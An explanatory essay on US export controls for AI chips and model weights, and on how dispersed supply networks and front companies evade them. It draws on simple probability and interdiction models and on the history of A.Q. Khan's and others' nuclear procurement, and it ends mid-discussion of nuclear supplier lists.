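# Can export controls on AI chips, model weights and know-how survive distributed supply networks?

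## What do AI export controls cover, and what would count as failure?

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or weapons uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, mainly to keep those chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS justified the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on the grounds that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance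 systems, and that China wants them in order to surpass the United States and its allies militarily.

A developer can build a leading AI model using chips from resellers, computing time from a cloud company in a third country, methods from published papers, and the skills of engineers who change jobs. Customs officers therefore can't stop the model at a port as they could a single article, and none of the suppliers has to know about the whole project. Whether export controls can withstand this kind of buying depends on how far the law reaches and what one expects the controls to achieve.

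### What a frontier model needs, and what a border can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, describes how developers make one. They first design an architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations, and write it in code. The program produces nothing useful until they train it, which means feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. BIS noted that architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so most of the value lies in the weights.

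Training a frontier model also takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and engineers who can keep them working together. Some of what those engineers know is in papers, but much of it is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and hard to write down, such as which data to leave out or what to do when a training run goes wrong in its third week.

Of these items, only the chips are visible at a border. They travel in heavy servers with serial numbers and customs papers, and they are hard to hide in use because they draw so much power. An Nvidia H100, the field's common unit of comparison, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Data and weights are files and can cross borders over a network. Engineers go through passport control, but the check doesn't reveal what they know.

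*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for starting with chips: computing power is detectable, a government can exclude people from it, and it comes in countable amounts, while data, algorithms and finished models lack these properties. The survey also warns that chip controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after the sale, spot its diversion through a third country, and stop buyers from renting equivalent power or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, and customs officials may never see a chip again after it crosses the border.

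### How the law measures a chip

US law rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts both steps. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

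The server version of the H100 peaks at about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed but halves the bit length, so the TPP stays about the same. Nvidia's advertised speeds are often twice as high because they assume that half the numbers are zero, but TPP is calculated without that assumption. The control on advanced chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. The threshold is lower for chips that fit their performance into a small area.

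To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. A chip with half the H100's TPP counts as half a unit. The conversion is rough. A count based on TPP alone treats Nvidia's H200 as equal to the H100 because their TPP is the same, even though the H200 has larger and faster memory, which helps a good deal in running big models.

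### One shipment through the rules

Suppose Meranti Cloud, an invented company in Kuala Lumpur, orders 128 servers from an assembler in Taiwan. Each server holds eight H100s, so the order contains 1,024 chips. According to the instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces, licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip, which comes to about 16.2 million for this order.

The assembler in Taiwan is subject to BIS's rules, even though a Taiwanese factory made the chips and the servers will never enter the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, covers everything in the United States and all US-origin goods wherever they are. It also covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent by value. For chips, the most important provision is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made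 item falls under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on such equipment and software, so the rule covers the chips in these servers.

Not all goods that come under the regulations need a licence. The assembler next looks up the goods on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and reasons for control. Advanced chips have the code 3A090, and computers built around them 4A090. It then checks the destination. Since 19 November 2026 these items have needed a licence for Malaysia, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting duties. Before that date BIS enforced no licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination. If Meranti had ordered in the summer of 2026, the need for a licence would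 have depended on who it was and what it planned to do.

Those are the end-user and end-use tests. Under a rule in force since November 2023, if Meranti's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, the sale needs a licence wherever the servers go, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts from a presumption of denial. The assembler must also search the Entity List, which names people and addresses that BIS reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. A buyer can get around the list by registering a new name. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of some listed firms, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then suspended the extension for a year. If Meranti is a front company, which buys in its own name to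 hide the real customer, it will not be on any list.

End-use controls depend on what the seller knows about the purpose of the goods. Part 744 of the regulations, *Control Policy* (BIS, 2024), contains these controls, including a section that restricts microprocessors for military uses. Knowledge includes awareness that a restricted use is highly probable, and a seller cannot avoid responsibility by ignoring warning signs. Catch-all controls apply the same test to unlisted goods. The pumps and cable trays in Meranti's order probably have the code EAR99, for unlisted items, and most buyers can get them without a licence. A licence is required if the seller knows, or has reason to suspect, that they are meant for a forbidden use, such as chip production at a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips.

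Suppose the servers arrive, and six months later Meranti sells half of them to a firm in Shenzhen. That is a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as sending an item under its rules from one foreign country to another, and it needs its own licence. Without one, it is diversion, which means moving a controlled item from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. The obligation legally follows the chips for life, but enforcing it depends on somebody noticing that they have gone.

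Export controls also cover knowledge. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. BIS's guidance page *Deemed Exports* treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality and exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals. So if the assembler's office in California shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has made a deemed export to China, which may need a licence depending on the technology. The regulations don't cover published information, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software, so the office would not need a licence if the same files were freely available on the internet.

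### The rules since 2022

The rules for AI chips have changed often enough that any claim about whether "the controls" worked needs a date.

- October 2022: BIS issued the first version of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It put advanced chips, the computers that contain them and supercomputer projects in China under licence. It also restricted the equipment for making such chips, so that China could not simply produce its own.
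- October 2023: A revision, in force from 17 November, simplified the technical test and widened the list of countries. It added the worldwide requirement for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and five new "red flags" to help sellers recognise suspicious orders.
- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country in the world, and for the first time controlled the weights of certain closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule; Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions protests from industry and allied governments. The announcement left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms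 still stood. It did, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026.
- January 2026: BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
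- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since the 19th, formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It put chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil under licence because of the risk of diversion, and it extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent out computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms on a large scale.

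### Four standards of success

People want different things from export controls, including denial, delay, higher cost and visibility. News that banned chips have turned up in China is therefore not enough to show whether a control has failed.

Denial, the strictest standard, means that the buyer never gets the capability. It is what most people have in mind when they say that controls "don't work". Controls can meet this standard even if some chips are smuggled, because it applies to the capability rather than to each item. Smuggling a thousand H100s is illegal, but nobody can train a 2026 frontier model on them in a reasonable time. Theft of weights is much more serious, because a single stolen copy is the whole model.

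A control succeeds by delay if the buyer gets there later than it would have without the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cares about delay. When companies complained that its 2022 rule gave them no time to prepare, it replied that a six-month wait would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. A control can also succeed by imposing other burdens on the buyer, such as paying a smuggler's margin, using weaker hardware, or having good engineers spend a year making unsuitable chips do the job.

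Visibility means that the controller can see what the buyer is doing, and it can conflict with denial. A buyer with no hope of a licence has every reason to use front companies, which hide its activity from the controller, whereas a buyer who can get a licence has to disclose information to apply. The January 2026 policy leans towards visibility. Applicants must describe how the customer screens its own users and list remote users in China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. BIS also wrote in the Federal Register that the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Because that aim is to keep a lead, a good many chips can reach China without defeating it.

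An invented case shows how much the verdict on a control can depend on the standard used. A Chinese laboratory wants 50,000 H100s to train a model that would match the best in the world. It could get them in three months on an open market. Under the controls, it has to buy through brokers who can find 4,000 a month, which takes twelve and a half months. The laboratory then trains its model, so the control has failed completely by the standard of denial, but it has delayed the laboratory by nine and a half months. If the brokers add 40 per cent to a price of $30,000 a chip, the control has also cost the laboratory an extra $600 million. The controller learned nothing about the purchases, because the brokers used front companies.

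How much those nine and a half months matter depends on what other developers do in that time. According to figures Ansari cites, the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace it triples while the laboratory waits, so 50,000 chips that would have been enough to train a frontier system now provide about a third of the computing power needed. Better training methods reduce this shortfall because they let the laboratory do more with the chips it has.

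Delay and cost are also hard to measure because both require a comparison with a world without the controls, which nobody can observe. Controls may also push buyers towards other suppliers. In its 2023 rule, BIS printed a constituent's warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American exporters. If that happens, a control can slow China's laboratories for several years but still leave them with a domestic supplier outside the reach of American licensing.

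## When does spreading supply across many actors defeat a control?

Buying from many suppliers helps a great deal with some goods and very little with others. Much depends on whether the project needs every one of several different things or just enough of one thing.

An input is essential if a buyer cannot build the capability without it and cannot readily replace it. An input is substitutable if another supplier, or another kind of product, can replace it. A uranium bomb needs both enriched uranium and a workable design, and extra uranium doesn't make up for having no design. A laboratory short of computing power has more options. It can get the same chip from another reseller if one fails to deliver, or use a larger number of weaker chips and accept the loss of efficiency.

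### Ten inputs, all of them needed

Suppose a project needs ten essential inputs. Each has one supplier, and the buyer has a 0.8 chance of getting each input, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the buyer fails about nine times in ten even though each purchase is likely to succeed.

More suppliers change this quickly. If there are n essential inputs and m independent suppliers for each, and each supplier delivers with probability p, the chance of a complete set is:

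P = [1 − (1 − p)^m]^n

The term (1 − p)^m is the chance that all m suppliers of an input fail. With two suppliers for each of the ten inputs, the buyer's chance of getting all ten rises from 0.11 to 0.66, and with three it rises to 0.92, even though the individual suppliers are no more reliable.

The same formula describes a buyer who has one supplier for each input but can try again after a failure, with m now counting the attempts. If a round of orders takes three months, the buyer has a 66 per cent chance of holding the full set after six months and a 92 per cent chance after nine. On average it needs 2.3 rounds, or about seven months, compared with three months for an uncontrolled buyer. The control therefore delays the capability by about four months instead of denying it. The control is more effective if a failed purchase has lasting consequences, such as an arrest or a supplier who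 stops dealing with the buyer.

A controller does best by targeting inputs with few suppliers. Suppose a buyer needs ten inputs, nine with three suppliers each and one with a single supplier, and each supplier has a 0.8 chance of delivering. If the controller cuts the single supplier's chance to 0.2, the buyer's chance of getting all ten inputs falls to 0.19. If every input instead has three suppliers and the controller cuts all thirty suppliers' chances to 0.7, the buyer's chance is still 0.76.

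### A hundred shipments of the same thing

Now suppose the buyer needs only one kind of chip, in quantity, and orders it in 100 small shipments. If customs officers have a 2 per cent chance of catching each shipment, they have an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of catching at least one. On average, though, the buyer loses only 2 per cent of the chips and can make up for that by ordering two extra shipments.

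Splitting the order makes the buyer's losses more predictable but doesn't reduce them on average. One large consignment with the same 0.02 chance of seizure has the same expected loss, but carries a small risk of losing everything. With 100 shipments, the buyer will probably lose only a small share of the goods.

Losses on this scale would barely raise the price either. A broker who loses a share q of the goods has to charge 1/(1 − q) times the normal price to recover their cost, which is about 2 per cent extra when q is 0.02. If smuggled chips sell at a premium of 40 per cent, officers may be seizing far more than 2 per cent of them (nearly 29 per cent, if seizures were the only extra cost), or brokers may be charging for scarcity and the risk of prison.

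Spreading supply across many actors can defeat a control when buyers can copy the good, because one leak is enough. If thieves make 100 independent attempts to steal a model's weights, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one works. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett adds that a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had. Buyers can't copy chips in this way, so a control that stops half the flow still keeps half the chips from them.

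### When one catch exposes the rest

The 2 per cent figure assumes that the other shipments continue after one is caught. Suppose instead that the shipments travel one after another, and that the first catch leads investigators to everyone involved and ends the trade. Then only about 42 of the 100 shipments arrive on average, so the buyer's losses rise from 2 per cent to more than 57 per cent, even though officers are no better at detecting each shipment.

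A buyer can limit its losses by keeping its suppliers from knowing about one another. If ten brokers carry ten shipments each, and a catch ends only one broker's run, about 90 shipments arrive. A government can therefore gain more by learning how brokers are connected than by inspecting more shipments, because doubling the inspection rate against 100 unconnected shipments only raises the average loss from two shipments to four.

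The goods themselves can also connect actors in a network. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery describes this in the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which sold uranium enrichment equipment. Its customers' machines all used the same parts, so those parts became warning signs, and the discovery of the suppliers exposed Pakistan's programme and aspects of the customers' plans.

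Dependence among suppliers can also raise or lower a buyer's chance of getting all ten essential inputs. If each input's three suppliers all buy from one factory and fail together when it stops selling, that input effectively has one supplier, and the buyer's chance of a full set drops from 0.92 back to 0.11. But if a single broker handles all ten inputs and has a 0.8 chance of delivering everything and otherwise delivers nothing, the buyer's chance of a full set is 0.8, compared with 0.11 from ten unconnected suppliers. This gives buyers a good reason to use a single broker, but it also means the controller has only one person to find.

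### Choosing what to block

These sums treat time crudely, and a delay to one part of a project often doesn't delay the whole. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a "proliferator" who wants a first small batch of uranium bombs as soon as possible, and an "interdictor" who can delay a limited number of the project's tasks, for instance through embargoes or sabotage. The project has about 200 tasks and 600 links between them that fix their order. It takes as long as the chain of tasks that takes longest, known as the critical path.

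In simplified form, the interdictor solves:

T* = max over X of [ min over Y of T(X, Y) ]

X is the set of tasks that the interdictor delays. Y is the proliferator's plan, including which of three uranium enrichment methods it uses and which tasks it speeds up with extra money and labour. T is the completion time. The interdictor moves first. The proliferator sees which tasks have been delayed, then chooses the plan with the shortest completion time.

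The best target is sometimes a task off the critical path, because blocking it can delay the project more. In a small example from Brown and colleagues, blocking any task on the critical path delays the project by two weeks. Another task has two weeks of slack, but blocking it delays it by six weeks, so the project finishes four weeks late.

The main case is an imagined medium-sized developing country with uranium ore, a modern chemical industry, good universities and a budget of $380 million. With no blocks, it finishes in 260 weeks. The best single block extends this to 316 weeks and the best pair to about 350. Further blocks add less. The best plans found with three and four blocks gave 352 and 368 weeks, although the calculation could not rule out somewhat longer delays. Against two blocks, an extra $100 million saves the country about ten weeks.

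Keeping the two blocks secret adds only eight weeks. The proliferator takes 356 weeks if it never notices them and doesn't change its plans, and 348 if it sees them and adjusts. The difference is small because all three enrichment methods share a weak point, "cascade loading", in which operators feed uranium gas into a series of linked enrichment stages. Every plan the calculation produced included this task, and knowing where the controls are doesn't help a buyer much if all its routes require the same step.

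Obtaining the scarcest input also saves less time than one might expect. A proliferator that buys highly enriched uranium still needs 208 weeks, because it has to build the infrastructure to turn the uranium into a weapon.

These delays depend on inputs that Brown and colleagues chose. The costs are fictitious and each block adds a fixed delay, so the model doesn't measure how well a real embargo works. The model also assumes that the interdictor learns which enrichment method the proliferator has chosen before acting against that method. Without this knowledge, the interdictor could waste effort blocking centrifuge parts while the proliferator built a different kind of plant. The proliferator can switch among three known methods but cannot develop a new one.

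Export controls cannot reach cascade loading directly, because it happens inside the proliferator's own plant, where licensing officers cannot see it. They can affect it only through things the plant has to buy, such as pumps and piping, whose purchase was the other target in the secret plan. However, a real government can watch how a buyer responds and then act again, while the interdictor in the model moves only once. Brown and colleagues therefore treat their result as a lower bound on the delay that an interdictor can achieve. In *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) studied a related game in which chance affects the schedule, so the two sides compete over the expected completion time.

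### Hubs and rings

Brown and colleagues say little about who the suppliers are or how they know one another. Two articles in *International Security* from the mid-2000s give conflicting accounts of this, and the difference matters for any control on a dispersed trade.

Braun and Chyba (2004) argued in *Proliferation Rings* that as developing countries outside the formal groups of nuclear exporters learned to make nuclear and missile parts, they could trade with each other for what they lacked and stop buying from the countries that ran the controls. Their leading example was a reported swap of North Korean missiles for Pakistani enrichment technology. If such rings developed fully, they wrote, existing export controls would become "moot". The argument rests on cases rather than a formal model, and many of the press reports behind it cite unnamed officials. It also assumes that the members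 of a ring have complementary skills and can use what they buy.

Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, doubted that last assumption. Iran, North Korea and Libya had not significantly cut their development times, despite the help they received, because they lacked tacit knowledge, which a supplier can't hand over with the blueprints. In a passage quoted on the blog Duck of Minerva, Montgomery argues that this difficulty helped give the networks a hub-and-spoke structure. The customers depended on a few experienced suppliers, so governments could do the most damage to the networks by targeting the hubs with a mix of benefits and credible threats.

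The effect of removing one member depends heavily on the network's shape. Suppose one hub supplies 20 customers. If investigators remove a member at random, they have a 1 in 21 chance of picking the hub, and otherwise the remaining 19 customers keep buying as before. If they know who the hub is and remove it, nobody can buy anything. If instead every member can supply every other, removing any one of the 21 leaves the other 20 trading, no matter how much investigators know about the network.

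Braun and Chyba accepted that hubs existed. They compared North Korea's missile sales to a wheel with the country at its hub, and placed Pakistan at the centre of the trade in enrichment technology. The disagreement is over whether customers eventually learn enough to do without the hub. Montgomery's later essay gives some support to each side: Libya and Iran were slow to make their own centrifuge parts, but North Korea was probably making its own by 2009.

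A chip broker is much easier to replace than a centrifuge engineer, because reselling a sealed server takes money, contacts and a plausible company name but hardly any tacit knowledge. If hubs form in the chip trade, it will be for some reason other than scarce expertise. According to an abstract on the geography of Khan's supply networks, published by the Rising Powers Initiative, coordinators without a state's resources have to rely on commercial infrastructure and on places where political and economic conditions suit them, so their logistics often concentrate in a few territories. Private chip smugglers might cluster in a few trading cities for the same reason, even if there are hundreds of them. A government would then get further by working with those cities than by pursuing the firms.

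### Building around the obstacle

So far we have assumed that the list of inputs is fixed, but a determined buyer may redesign the product to work without the part they cannot get.

The gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs, is the best evidence for this objection. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined its development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s version without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. MIT News reported the finding that existing policies would not have stopped past programmes.

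Redesign delays a buyer only when no simpler product will do the job. Defenders of controls usually argue that redesign takes time, and that controls are meant to cause delay. Braun and Chyba say much the same about nuclear controls, which they expect may fail in the long run. But Kemp's estimates, as cited by Montgomery, suggest that a simpler design can be faster. Pakistan tried to buy the difficult parts for a centrifuge based on a sophisticated European design, and took six years to complete it. Programmes that avoided those parts by building simpler centrifuges at home took two years on average.

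A simple machine is enough for a first bomb because the technical requirements don't change. Kemp wrote, in the passage Nextgov quotes, that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while states have become more capable. The requirements for a frontier AI model keep rising. At the doubling rate Ansari cites, the computing power behind the best systems grows sixteenfold while a laboratory spends two years developing a replacement for a banned chip.

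Better training methods also weaken controls on any fixed level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, matching a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 5,600 in two years, few enough for a modest smuggling operation to supply. Controls on computing power should therefore be better at preserving a lead over a rival than at denying it a particular capability.

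### What the evidence should show

If this reasoning is right, controls should work best on essential inputs that few suppliers make and worst on things that are small and easy to resell or copy. AI chips fit both descriptions at different stages. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, so before the sale there are few sites to monitor. After the sale, the chips are spread across thousands of boxes that any dealer can resell. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new production than chips that sellers have already distributed. By the same reasoning, controls on chipmaking equipment should outlast controls on finished chips. If China replaced the equipment as quickly as it found smuggled chips, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

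Among resellers, seizures should be frequent, but supply should recover quickly as new firms replace those that close. A long drop in supply after one broker's arrest would mean that the trade depended on a hub. The price premium and the share of goods lost are better measures than the number of prosecutions, because a network that loses only one shipment in fifty can still produce many court cases.

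Controls on model weights will probably work completely until the first copy gets out, and hardly at all after that. How fast know-how spreads will probably depend on whether people can write it down. Published methods should spread within weeks, while skills that engineers learn on the job should spread more slowly, mostly when the engineers move.

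## How did nuclear programmes buy what they needed in pieces?

Governments were trying to control a dispersed trade in parts long before anyone restricted AI chips. From the 1970s onwards, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya set out to enrich uranium with equipment that few governments would knowingly have sold them. They bought it piece by piece from many firms. Inspectors and prosecutors later worked out much of what these countries received and what they managed to do with it.

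Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapon-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. One centrifuge raises the share only a little, so engineers must link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades to reach 90 per cent. Each machine has a rotor, a thin-walled tube that spins the gas. It also needs a casing, a motor, bearings, magnets and valves, many of which look like ordinary industrial goods.

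### Dutch designs and a list of suppliers

In the early 1970s A.Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a laboratory that did contract work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Khan gained access to classified centrifuge designs there in 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device. A veteran of the programme recalled that the Dutch partner was in a hurry to install a German machine and gave Khan a lot of design data.

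Khan left for Pakistan in 1975. Four years later, the Washington Post reported that he had taken "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints" (Mian, 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). The lists may have been as useful as any blueprints, since they identified firms that already knew how to make the parts.

Pakistan's buyers worked from embassies and through front companies and middlemen. *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* (Boureston and Russell, 2009) describes how the buyers ordered single components instead of complete assemblies, and sometimes only preforms, pieces of metal already close to their final shape. They hid important items in long lists of useless ones and paid suppliers enough to overlook the licence requirement. They also bought samples along with the means to copy them.

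Some of these purchases were very small. In 1980 a Canadian of Pakistani origin and two associates began buying high-frequency inverters, electrical components for centrifuges, through two small shops. They repackaged the inverters and sent nine shipments to Pakistan before the Canadian authorities caught them. Others were large and had official approval. In 1985 a German firm exported a plant for recovering tritium, a gas used in some nuclear weapons, after describing it on the licence papers as a heavy water purifier. One of Khan's main suppliers, the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies.

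Governments knew a good deal about this at the time. Boureston and Russell write that German foreign ministry officials passed on American intelligence about illegal transfers to Pakistan, but economics ministry officials let exports continue. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over the programme in April 1979, then offered to waive the sanctions nine months later because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Mian blames this choice of priorities. Pakistan's success is therefore only partly evidence about export controls, since they can't do much when the governments behind them put other goals first.

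### From buyer to seller

Khan's first foreign customer was Iran, which bought centrifuge designs and sample parts around 1987. By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced its first production centrifuge, the aluminium P1, with the faster steel P2, so Khan had old machines to sell. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), B.S.A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman who helped run the network, told them he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that an Iranian had paid about $3 million for them in cash, carried in two briefcases.

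Outsiders know less about North Korea, which seems to have received up to twenty centrifuges, drawings and a list of suppliers. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help with enrichment. According to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, and the Gulf War began three months after the offer.

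Libya was the most ambitious customer. The fullest account of its purchases comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes a meeting in January 1984 at which Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. The official declined because Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya changed its mind at the end of the 1980s and received some designs and components in January 1991. It started again in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for another 200.

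After two sample P2s arrived in September 2000, Libya ordered 5,000 and then raised the order to 10,000. Enrichment engineers measure output in separative work units, or SWU, and a P2 produces about 5 a year. It takes roughly 200 SWU to make a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, so the plant could have made:

10,000 × 5 ÷ 200 = 250 kilograms a year

Ten thousand P2 centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for ten bombs a year, at about 25 kilograms a bomb. Each P2 has around 100 different components, so Khan's network had to find about a million parts.

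### A million parts for Libya

The network spread the work across several countries and chose each workshop for what it could make. The table combines the police account with *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005). Some details about individual suppliers rest on Tahir's word.

| Place | Contribution to the Libyan order |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and sample machines |
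| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of all components |
| Turkey | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets, assembled partly from European subcomponents |
| Switzerland | Valves, materials and technical advice |
| South Africa | Equipment to feed uranium gas into the cascades and draw it out; an unsuccessful attempt at rotors |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and a furnace for a workshop in Libya |
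| Dubai | Repackaging and onward shipment |

The workshops sent finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, which name the final customer. Workers there repackaged the goods for Libya. Few officials in the chain had reason to connect aluminium parts leaving Malaysia with motors leaving Turkey.

The Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), had about 30 permanent staff and normally machined parts for vehicles and the oil industry. It bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, in grades that the police said were uncontrolled, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. A delivery note in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* lists a thick aluminium tube 2.3 metres long, the kind SCOPE machined into two centrifuge casings. The factory made 14 types of component and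 shipped them to a trading company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003.

SCOPE's staff thought the parts were for oil and gas equipment. A Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed in the factory took back his drawings after each job and wiped them from the computers, and the staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets. The police concluded that the management hadn't known what it was making. The case was awkward for them because the prime minister's son held a stake in SCOPE's parent company (Taipei Times, 2008), but Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware. Malaysia's nuclear licensing experts couldn't confirm from photographs the police showed them that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

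American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. On 4 October 2003 the authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Libya, and removed five containers. The police inventory lists about 25,400 parts. These included 2,208 casings, enough for less than a quarter of the 10,000 machines.

Even with good intelligence, the search missed another container of P2 parts on the same ship, according to *IAEA*, an Arms Control Association article on the unanswered questions about Libya. Tahir claimed that he sent electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later and that it reached Libya without trouble.

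The seizure damaged the network far more than the loss of five containers alone would have. Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programme, then handed over details of what it had ordered and paid for. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, and prosecutors opened cases in about ten countries. One seizure exposed the rest of the network, but this required a customer's cooperation. Since 1995, the IAEA had held Iraqi papers describing an offer Khan made in 1990, but Pakistan and Khan denied the offer, and the network kept trading for another eight years.

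### Iraq and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq often bought openly and with a licence. Its commercial attaché in Bonn learned how to describe equipment so that European officials would approve it. In 1987 an Iraqi front company bought half of H+H Metalform, a small German maker of flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin, strong tubes. These machines can produce rocket casings, centrifuge rotors or gas cylinders. H+H supplied Iraq with about $25 million worth of equipment for its rocket and missile programmes. The company declared that the machines were for civilian products such as gas cylinders and lamp-posts, and Germany nearly always granted export permits.

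Iraq also bought expertise. Boureston and Russell describe Karl Heinz Schaab, a German engineer who felt passed over when he left a Urenco contractor and whose own small firm was short of work. He sold Iraq centrifuge blueprints for $40,000, made rotors for it and installed a test rotor in a Baghdad laboratory. Iraq paid him about $1 million in all.

Besides centrifuges, Iraq put a great deal of work into electromagnetic separation, an inefficient enrichment method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then dropped. Instead of precision rotors, it needs large magnets and vacuum chambers, which export officials paid little attention to in the 1980s. Inspectors discovered the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. A control list built around modern methods can leave out older ones that may be good enough for a buyer willing to accept their inefficiency.

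Iran used embassies and middlemen in much the same way, and sometimes universities. Universities are useful as fronts because they routinely buy laboratory equipment. In 1991 Sharif University of Technology in Tehran ordered centrifuge components from an Austrian firm and ring magnets from a German one.

### Longer lists, and rules for what is not on them

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a member may supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making bomb material only if the material the equipment handles will be under IAEA inspection. The treaty doesn't list the equipment, so a group of exporting countries, now called the Zangger Committee, began drawing up a list in 1971. After India's 1974 test, seven supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules also cover technology such as the centrifuge blueprints that Khan took.

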